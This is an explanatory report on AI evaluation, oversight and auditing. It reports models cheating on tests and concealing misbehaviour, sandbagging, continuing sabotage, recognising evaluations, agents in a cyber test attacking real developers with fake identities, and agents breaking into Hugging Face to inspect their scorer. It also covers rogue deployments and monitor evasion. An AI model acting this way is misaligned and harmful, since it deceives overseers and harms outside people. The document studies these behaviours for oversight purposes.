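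AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. The interval for 6 in 10 is about 31% to 83%, which overlaps with the earlier one. If the nine successes were split at random among the twenty attempts, the two groups would differ by three or more about 37% of the time, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of improvement. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never done, in 3 of 10 attempts, so a real improvement is still the more likely explanation.

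Testers face a similar problem when they find nothing wrong. If a model does something harmful in 1% of runs, it has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without a harmful act, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. A clean record over 300 runs is therefore compatible with a rate of about 1%, which would mean 10,000 harmful acts a day if customers ran the model a million times daily. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 clean runs.

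These calculations assume that runs do not influence each other. RAND saw one AI model build on the progress another model had made against the same target. Linked runs provide less information than the same number of independent runs. The intervals also cover only the variation between repeated attempts on one network, and the success rate could be very different on another network.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

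METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods the task prohibited. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calls this cheating, and detected more of it than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software.

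Someone then has to decide how to score the cheating. If a model solves a task honestly in five of ten attempts, cheats in three and fails in two, its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the three attempts, the rate is five out of seven, or 71%. METR's own results varied far more:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
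|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its behaviour were the same. Each rule has a defect. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for a skill the task was not meant to measure. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR without data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

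METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but this judgement depended little on the 11.3-hour figure. METR based the judgement on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

Cheating is common in AISI's tests as well. AISI found that every model it checked attempted to cheat, and that asking the models about it did not reliably reveal it. The Decoder gives AISI's rates for five of the models, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated. Evaluators therefore have to inspect the records of successful runs before counting those runs as successes.

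### The report and the developer's response

AISI reports the token budget for its range test and says that the range had no defenders, which helps readers interpret the score. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

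Readers can disagree about what a result means even when the report is clear. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a few months without one cannot show that the ability is harmless.

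A developer can respond to a bad result by repairing its safeguards, retraining the model, limiting who may use it, or releasing it anyway. AISI helped prompt the repairs that Brundage and colleagues report. It has also worked voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, and it now attacks the internal monitors that AI companies use.

The effect of the range test is less clear. AISI reports no repair that Anthropic made because of it. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview, but AISI does not connect the initiative to its test. A developer cannot simply patch the ability the test measured as it would a faulty filter, because defenders can use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems.

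### Why a capability test cannot establish safety

Completing a task proves that a model can do it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's abilities. Failing a task does not establish an upper bound. Until Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a tester could truthfully have reported that no model had done so, but that report would have poorly predicted what the next model could do.

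A developer who wants to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability therefore needs more than a low test score. AISI has published a template for such an "inability" argument about cyberattacks. It is a kind of safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The developer would have to show that the tasks cover the realistic routes to harm, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

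The inability argument does not apply to a model that can carry out the attack. Its safety depends on who can use it, how well its safeguards work, how strong its targets' defences are, and what it tends to do without being asked. Tests of these tendencies can raise new doubts. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had found no unprompted sabotage of research by the models it tested. But in a separate test of whether models would continue sabotage, Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, while the newer Opus 4.7 never did.

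GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents inside the company. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it means evaluators could not judge a model by its behaviour alone. METR says that checking whether a model has learned to evade the monitors would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

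### Models that recognise tests

A test predicts a model's real behaviour only if the model behaves the same way in the test and in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that detects a test might behave unusually well, hide an ability, or take risks because it treats the situation as unreal.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model was given 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had to identify which came from tests. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors.

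The benchmark measures whether a model can answer that question, but not whether it considers the question unprompted. The result also depends on the material. When Li and colleagues compared real sessions produced by different models, the model that produced a session explained about 11% of the variation in scores. They now correct for this.

Reading a model's reasoning catches only some of the cases in which it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models with public weights and found a signal inside each that separated test prompts from ordinary chats better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The test prompts came from standard benchmarks and the chats from real users, so part of the signal may reflect differences in style.

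The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous remarks about being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores.
- In its closest like-for-like comparison, *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that a remark about a safety test raised refusals by about 4 percentage points, while a remark about a capability test had no clear effect.
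- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed such remarks in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by altering its internal signals. In some cases the model then misbehaved more.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks had little effect on behaviour.

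The effect evidently varies with the model and the test, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from a safety score.

Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic, as AISI has done with its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts against its developers' or users' intentions. This is difficult. When AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

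With white-box access, testers can also suppress the model's internal signal of evaluation awareness and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers can check their detection methods on models built for the purpose, such as the one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which has a marker that labels each instance of awareness. An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who did so because a frontier model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

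### When a test reaches real people

In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took harmful action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that it ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 broke the limits in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

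AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. A mistake in some of the instructions made the task seem impossible without going out of bounds, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. No system monitored the runs in real time. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July through its general security monitoring and contained it within about an hour.

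Some agents also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The one-in-five figure describes this test and is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do the same elsewhere.

The agent's reasoning shows how evaluation awareness can make a test more dangerous. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent thought the software platform was probably real but seems to have concluded that the developers it targeted were part of the test. AISI says it cannot yet be certain what the agent believed.

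Anthropic has reported four other incidents, all in cyber tests built by one evaluation partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. OpenAI has also reported incidents, including a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face that METR later investigated.

These cases call for different precautions. Anthropic's partner needed to confirm that its test environment was isolated before the agents started. AISI knew that its agents could reach the internet and needed to restrict what they could do there. It now plans to justify internet access each time rather than allow it by default, to monitor runs as they happen and block prohibited actions, and to check that each task has a legitimate solution. In October it published an account of the security changes it had made so far and the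 work that remained.

A sealed environment is less realistic, and a model may more easily recognise it as a test. AISI has nevertheless moved some of this work into simulation. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Those tests put no real developers at risk, but a model that recognised the simulation might have behaved differently with real ones.

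## How can a public body oversee AI systems already in use?

To oversee AI systems already in use, a public body has to find out which systems exist, sort them by risk and require an assessment before deployment. It then has to monitor them so that it can order repairs or withdrawal. It needs to do this even when an institute has tested the underlying model, because most people deal with a finished product rather than the model alone.

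Suppose a recruitment firm uses the invented chatbot company's model to rank nurses for hospital jobs. Even a perfect record of refusing weapons requests would not show whether the ranking is fair. The firm adds data from ten years of hiring decisions by managers who disliked career breaks, and software that discards everyone outside the top 20. Some recruiters check the ranking, while others accept it because they have 400 applications to get through. Then a hospital starts using the same scores to choose whom to dismiss, which nobody tested them for. Any of these things can cause harm without any change to the model.

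An assessor has to examine the product as customers use it. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and certifies products, announced such a test in October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the test covers a chatbot or similar application together with the customer's own data, prompts and filters. A public body also needs to know who uses the product and what happened to the people it affected.

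### Finding and sorting the systems

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for all these steps. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with the changes lawmakers made in July 2026. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

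The rules for "high-risk" systems do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change. A firm that launches its ranking tool in November 2027 could avoid the rules for years by not changing the design significantly.

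The inventory will be an EU database. Before selling a system for most of the listed uses, the provider must register it and describe its purpose. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, but private employers need not. A regulator could therefore look up the ranking tool but not find out from the database which private hospitals use it. An authority can fine a provider that fails to register.

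Providers first decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed use if the system performs only a narrow task, such as putting applications into a standard format, but it must record its reasons and register the claim. A system that profiles people can never qualify, so the nurse-ranking tool is high-risk. An authority that disagrees with a provider's claim can reclassify the system and order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules.

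For products, the main issue is whether the AI is a safety component. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made the July changes, software used only for convenience or efficiency does not count as one unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has also drafted guidelines on classification.

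### Who assesses a system before use

A notified body is an independent assessor, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to check products against EU law. Most providers of listed systems will not need one.

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit, education and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and similar uses | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
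| Medical devices and other regulated products | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management and technical file, signs a declaration and puts the system on sale. The authority receives only the database entry unless it asks for the file, which the provider must keep for ten years. The recruitment firm could therefore sell a badly tested ranking tool throughout the EU before any outsider had looked at it. New York City, by contrast, requires an independent bias audit of some hiring tools.

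A notified body reads the system's technical documentation and reviews the provider's quality management, and it can obtain the training and test data. If the provider's tests are inadequate, it can require further tests or run its own. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model. It can refuse a certificate, and if the training data are the reason, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. Under the European Union's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* (2024), it must tell the authority that supervises it about every certificate it issues, refuses, suspends or withdraws. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) notes that scholars have criticised the use of private assessors who have contracts with the providers they assess.

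### The technical file and later changes

The technical file has to let an outsider reconstruct what the provider built and why the provider believed the system was safe. For the ranking tool, it would cover the intended purpose, the model version, the software around it, where the training data came from and how the firm cleaned them. It would also contain the known risks, the instructions for recruiters, a plan for monitoring the tool after sale, and signed test reports with accuracy figures for different groups of applicants. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

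VDE, a German technology association, explains that a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. A change is substantial if the original assessment did not cover it and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For example, a firm might state in its documentation that it will retrain its hiring tool every six months and release a new version only if the gap in error rates between men and women stays below two percentage points. Retraining within that plan would not require a new assessment, but adding video interviews probably would.

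The hospital that used the ranking to choose whom to dismiss would have changed the tool's purpose and so become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The recruitment firm would normally have to give the hospital the documentation and some technical access, and tell it about known failure modes. The case is harder when the chatbot company updates its model, because the recruitment firm's product then changes without the firm deciding anything. The July amendments require the two companies to agree in writing on information and technical access. Unless that agreement also covers notice of updates, the firm may first learn of a change from its customers' complaints.

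### Are there enough notified bodies?

Accreditation alone does not make a certifier a notified body. The Future of Life Institute explains that a national "notifying authority" must first assess and designate it. In March 2026, BSI announced temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council to assess biometric AI (BSI, 2026). DEKRA, a German testing company, has also announced accreditation from the same council. In October, BSI was still working toward designation, so it could help customers prepare but could not issue the legal certificate.

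Delays in setting standards make the shortage worse. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. A provider of biometric AI can assess its own system only if it has applied such standards or a substitute from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, so the delay increases demand for these bodies.

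Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that designation might not be able to start until early 2027, and it expected bottlenecks as the August 2028 deadline approached. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a press release from a company selling software to these assessors, cites a Commission survey in which 71% of notified bodies said that a medical device certificate takes more than 13 months. If a body applied for designation in January 2027 and received it within six months, a 13-month assessment starting that July would end in August 2028, the month of the deadline.

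The July amendments work around this by letting existing medical notified bodies assess the AI in a device under their current designation, provided that earlier checks covered their independence and the competence of their staff. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. But BSI (2026) had already pointed out that authorities checked them for their knowledge of medical devices, not of AI. The EU may therefore have enough authorised assessors while some of them are still learning how to examine a model.

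### After release

The provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs for as long as the system is in use. The authority can demand the monitoring plan and the results, but it does not routinely receive the data. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short if a rejected applicant takes a year to bring a case.

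Providers must report serious incidents to the authority without being asked. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a widespread breach or an infrastructure failure. It must then investigate, and must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

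Incident reports are a poor way to detect discrimination. A nurse whose job application is rejected doesn't know how the screening tool ranked anyone else, and one rejection proves very little. If the tool passes 30% of applicants without career breaks and 18% of equally qualified applicants with them, the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of results. An authority that waits for reports will probably miss the pattern, so it needs to request the results itself.

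An investigator can demand documents and data, inspect premises without warning, and obtain a product under a false identity to test it. The investigator can access source code only if it is necessary and other methods have failed. If the system breaks the rules, the authority can order the provider to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it within 15 working days at most. It can also order action on a system that follows the rules but proves dangerous. A company that hosts its own software can switch it off in minutes, but this does not reverse decisions already made, such as hospitals' rejections of nurses.

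### A diagnostic device from file to report

A hypothetical company makes software that checks chest X-rays for lung tumours. The software clears scans that look normal, and radiologists read only the scans it flags. European medical-device law requires a notified body to examine this kind of software, so the AI Act treats it as high-risk.

According to the company's file, the software found 95 of 100 tumours in scans from two hospitals. The notified body asks for the results by age, sex and type of X-ray machine, and discovers that only three of the 100 tumours were in scans from portable machines. It orders another test. The software does poorly, so the company excludes portable machines from the intended purpose and receives its certificate.

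A year later, one hospital updates its X-ray machines and the images come out slightly darker. The software now finds only 80% of tumours. The hospital takes 20,000 scans a year, and 1% of them show a tumour, so the number of missed tumours rises from 10 a year to 40. Nobody notices at first, because no radiologist reads the scans where the software missed a tumour.

The monitoring plan determines how long this lasts. Suppose it requires radiologists to reread 500 randomly chosen cleared scans a month. They would find about one missed tumour every four months at the old rate, and about one a month at the new rate. Finding three in three months would be a fairly clear warning, because three or more would turn up less than 5% of the time at the old rate. By then the software would have missed tumours in about ten patients at this hospital. A plan that relied on complaints could take much longer,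 since a patient may not learn of a missed tumour until it has spread.

One of the ten patients dies, and the hospital finds the tumour on the earlier scan. It informs the company, which has 10 days to report the death to the medical-device authority. For medical devices, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, so a central AI authority might never hear about the death unless the two authorities share records.

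The company warns every hospital that has the same X-ray update and stops the software from clearing scans there. Radiologists reread the scans the software has cleared since the update. The company then retrains the software on darker images. If the file had set out this kind of retraining and a minimum test result, the AI Act would not require a new assessment, though medical-device law might still require approval. In its next periodic safety report, the company gives the number of devices sold, estimates how many patients they have been used on, and describes the missed tumours and the correction. It also has to argue that the benefits still outweigh the risks.

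### One overseer or many?

The medical-device authority could handle most of that case because it already had an incident system and the power to act. The ranking tool may have no such regulator. A country can have one central body oversee all AI applications, or it can leave oversight to sector regulators and provide a central team of technical specialists to help those regulators.

A central overseer can recognise a fault that appears in several industries. Suppose an update causes the chatbot company's model to misread some dates. The medical regulator learns that a few patients were called back too late, the banking regulator sees odd credit refusals, and an employment authority hears from nurses whose experience the tool has miscounted. Each looks like a small local error. An overseer that received all three reports could trace them to the same model and have it repaired once. AI specialists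 are scarce, and a central overseer would need only one group of them.

Sector regulators are better placed than a central overseer to judge how much an error matters and what would happen without the system. If a hospital has too few radiologists, withdrawing software that misses 20% of tumours might leave patients waiting three months for anyone to read their scans. A medical regulator can weigh the missed tumours against the delay. A central overseer would have to learn medicine, lending and recruitment, and companies might need approval from both regulators for one product.

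Sector regulators supported by a strong central team seem the better default, because most decisions about an application depend on where it is used. The central team's main purpose is to spot faults that appear across sectors, so it should automatically receive every regulator's incident reports. Someone must also oversee uses that no sector regulator covers. A data protection authority can oversee some of them, as Britain's did when it audited recruitment tools.

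The EU is combining centralised oversight with oversight divided among many authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found in July 2025 that the few available national plans centralised the supervision of notified bodies but split enforcement for AI systems among many authorities. The July 2026 amendments then gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Other authorities still oversee AI in regulated products and in several sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure. Separate EU rules cover the general-purpose models themselves.

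This arrangement assigns the AI specialists to cases where one company controls both the model and the product, but it can be slow. If a national authority suspects that a system the Office supervises breaks the law, it can ask the Office to investigate. The Office then has up to four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't, and a hiring tool could reject many applicants in that time.

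### Usage data from model developers

Incident reports are hard to interpret without knowing how often people use a system. If one model has 40 reported incidents in 40 million uses and another has 10 in 1 million, the second has ten times the incident rate despite having fewer incidents. This is why the periodic report on the X-ray software includes an estimate of the number of patients. Developers of general-purpose models have comparable figures, but governments rarely receive them.

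In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop proposed that governments collect and combine three kinds of data: which products companies have built a model into, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. For example, a health ministry might learn that hospitals had doubled their use of a model in six months, then check whether reports of wrong doses had also risen.

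The privacy objection is serious because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes. A government that received their conversations could use them for policing or immigration control, and people who feared this might stop asking for help. Removing names does not protect people when the text itself identifies them. Developers could send only counts, such as the number of medical conversations per month, and leave out any group smaller than 1,000 people. This would protect most users, but it would hide rare and dangerous uses, such as ten people seeking help with a biological weapon.

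Companies also have commercial reasons to object. Usage figures by industry could reveal a developer's largest customers and its plans. An incident report may describe a weakness that others could exploit before the developer fixes it. Legal limits on who may see the data would help, although a leak could still do damage.

Routine counts and incident reports need different rules. A government can use totals to learn how widely hospitals use a model, without reading any conversations. To investigate a death, it may need the full record of one conversation, which it could obtain through a specific legal order that the developer can challenge in court.

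## What must an auditor be allowed to see and publish?

An auditor must see enough to test a company's claims independently, and must be free to publish the conclusion, the reasons for it and a list of what the auditor could not check. AI companies have agreed to parts of this, mostly since the summer of 2026, but they still decide the rest themselves.

How much an auditor needs to see depends on the claim being checked. A few weeks with the public version of a chatbot may be enough to establish that it refuses most requests for help with weapons, but the same access would be useless for checking that no model inside the company has ever tried to get around its restrictions.

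### What each kind of access reveals

The invented chatbot company's product refused 970 of 1,000 requests for help with weapons. An auditor who uses only the public interface can't tell whether the model or the filters around it refused them. Suppose the auditor can also switch off the filters, and the model alone refuses only 700. The filters stopped the other 270, and a thief who stole the model's weights could run the model without them. Brundage and colleagues include the ability to switch off filters in the lowest level of access they recommend.

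A model's reasoning can change what an auditor should conclude from its refusals. If the model noted before 200 refusals that the request looked like a test, the auditor has less reason to expect the same refusals in real use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers ensure models' reasoning stays readable by humans.

A model can also recognise a test without any sign of this in its output, which is one reason auditors want access to its weights. With the weights, an auditor can suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested, or train away its refusals to find out what someone who stole the model could do with it. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now need this white-box access because models can recognise tests.

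Weights are the result of training, but they do not record how the company trained the model. Training records contain the tasks, the rewards and the intermediate versions of the model, known as checkpoints. An auditor could use these records to learn whether the company had trained the chatbot on the auditor's own 1,000 requests, or had rewarded it for cheating on unrelated tasks. Cheating learned this way might appear in the finished model only in situations no tester thought of.

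All of this concerns one model, but a company has many. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for cases where an audit correctly finds the best-known product well controlled but misses a riskier model elsewhere in the company. Logs of internal use help auditors avoid this because they record what AI agents did on real work inside the company, including agents built on models it never sells, and whether anyone noticed when the agents broke the rules.

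Auditors can use interviews to learn things nobody wrote down. An engineer might explain that the safety committee meets after the company has announced the launch date, or that everyone ignores one alarm because it goes off forty times a day. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Interviews are the easiest evidence for a company to influence, because it employs the people being interviewed.

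Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to keep some test questions private from the company, which is difficult if the company can see the requests they send.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade an audit mainly by how much the auditor still has to take on trust. The costs in the table are their estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

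| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with reasoning and a switch for the filters; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
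| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware itself; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

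A governance audit shows the difference between the first two levels. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the chatbot company's release policy, interviews the head of safety and finds nothing wrong. At AAL-2, the auditor also asks for the records of the last ten releases and finds that the committee approved two of them after the product had gone on sale.

Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the minimum for all frontier AI and the most advanced developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. They chose these levels partly because auditors can reach them. They count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. AAL-2 may still not be enough for the most dangerous models, because the auditor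 sees only samples and a company that set out to deceive it could probably do so.

At AAL-3 the auditor must be able to rule out large secret training runs, which requires compute accounting, the tracking of how a company uses its computing power. Even small gaps in the records matter. Suppose a company has a million chips and cannot explain what 3% of them did for 90 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, those 30,000 chips could have done about 9 × 10^25 operations, nearly the 10^26 that several American state laws use to define a frontier model. An auditor would need records of chip use that are nearly complete and hard to forge, and the cryptographic tools for producing them are not ready.

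At AAL-4, auditors must also consider the possibility that someone has tampered with the chips or the logging software. Brundage and colleagues envisage uses such as verifying an agreement on AI between the United States and China, where neither side would accept the other's word. Some of the technology exists in an early form. Anthropic and AISI have tried software from OpenMined that runs a test without showing either party the other's secrets, but only on small systems that are not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Some obstacles are institutional. AAL-3, for example, requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit and an oversight body to read the unredacted reports.

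### Reviews of a company's own risk report

A third-party compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety policy. A related review checks whether a company's published risk report supports its conclusions. The second review needs less access than a full audit because the company has already made the argument and the reviewer only looks for gaps in it.

METR (2026) did this for the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the dangers of AI that automates AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey about model use, and METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size and to the questions' framing and level of detail. Its own earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

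The review established that readers should not rely on the report's argument, but not that Anthropic's models were dangerous, since an unsupported conclusion can still be true. The report depended heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, though METR had seen some of it through other work.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

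Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential facts METR could disclose, and then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

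METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected that within months such deployments would become considerably harder to stop, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

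The terms were better than those for METR's tests of single models, because no company could block the report. But any company could have left without explanation before approving its confidential information, and METR would not have announced the departure. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out. A company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to leave, so the arrangement could make the industry look safer than it is.

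METR was unusually open about other compromises. It noted a redaction only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader can reasonably trust the report's overall finding, but cannot tell from it which of the four companies is most careful.

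### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them began messaging each other through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI then let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, work at its offices for six days.

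Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) read the agents' raw reasoning and concluded, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents broke in mainly to understand the program that scored them. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers to the test, but believed that the program would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. Someone who saw only the damage from the break-in might have guessed that the agents were stealing the answers.

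More access also changed the findings. OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that favours agents that took part in the attack. After the researchers pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and added 1,196 records of agents that had used the main message board, some of which the researchers already had. They traced 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them and estimated that they now had records of the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. They also corrected mistakes. On the third visit, for example, they learned that a word in the messages that they had taken for the name of a project phase was an agent's name.

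The researchers could not question an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had closed off access to it after the incident. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR has separately proposed investigations that would trace such behaviour to its causes, and The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

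METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the researchers free computing credits, of which they used about $400,000. That amount alone is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. The researchers needed so much computing because people could not have read the records in time. If the 1,300 or so records averaged a million tokens each, and many were longer, they would contain about a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them.

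The researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They found it adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's deceptive act was malicious. A model from another company might have been safer, but using one would have required OpenAI to let confidential records reach a competitor's system.

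### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

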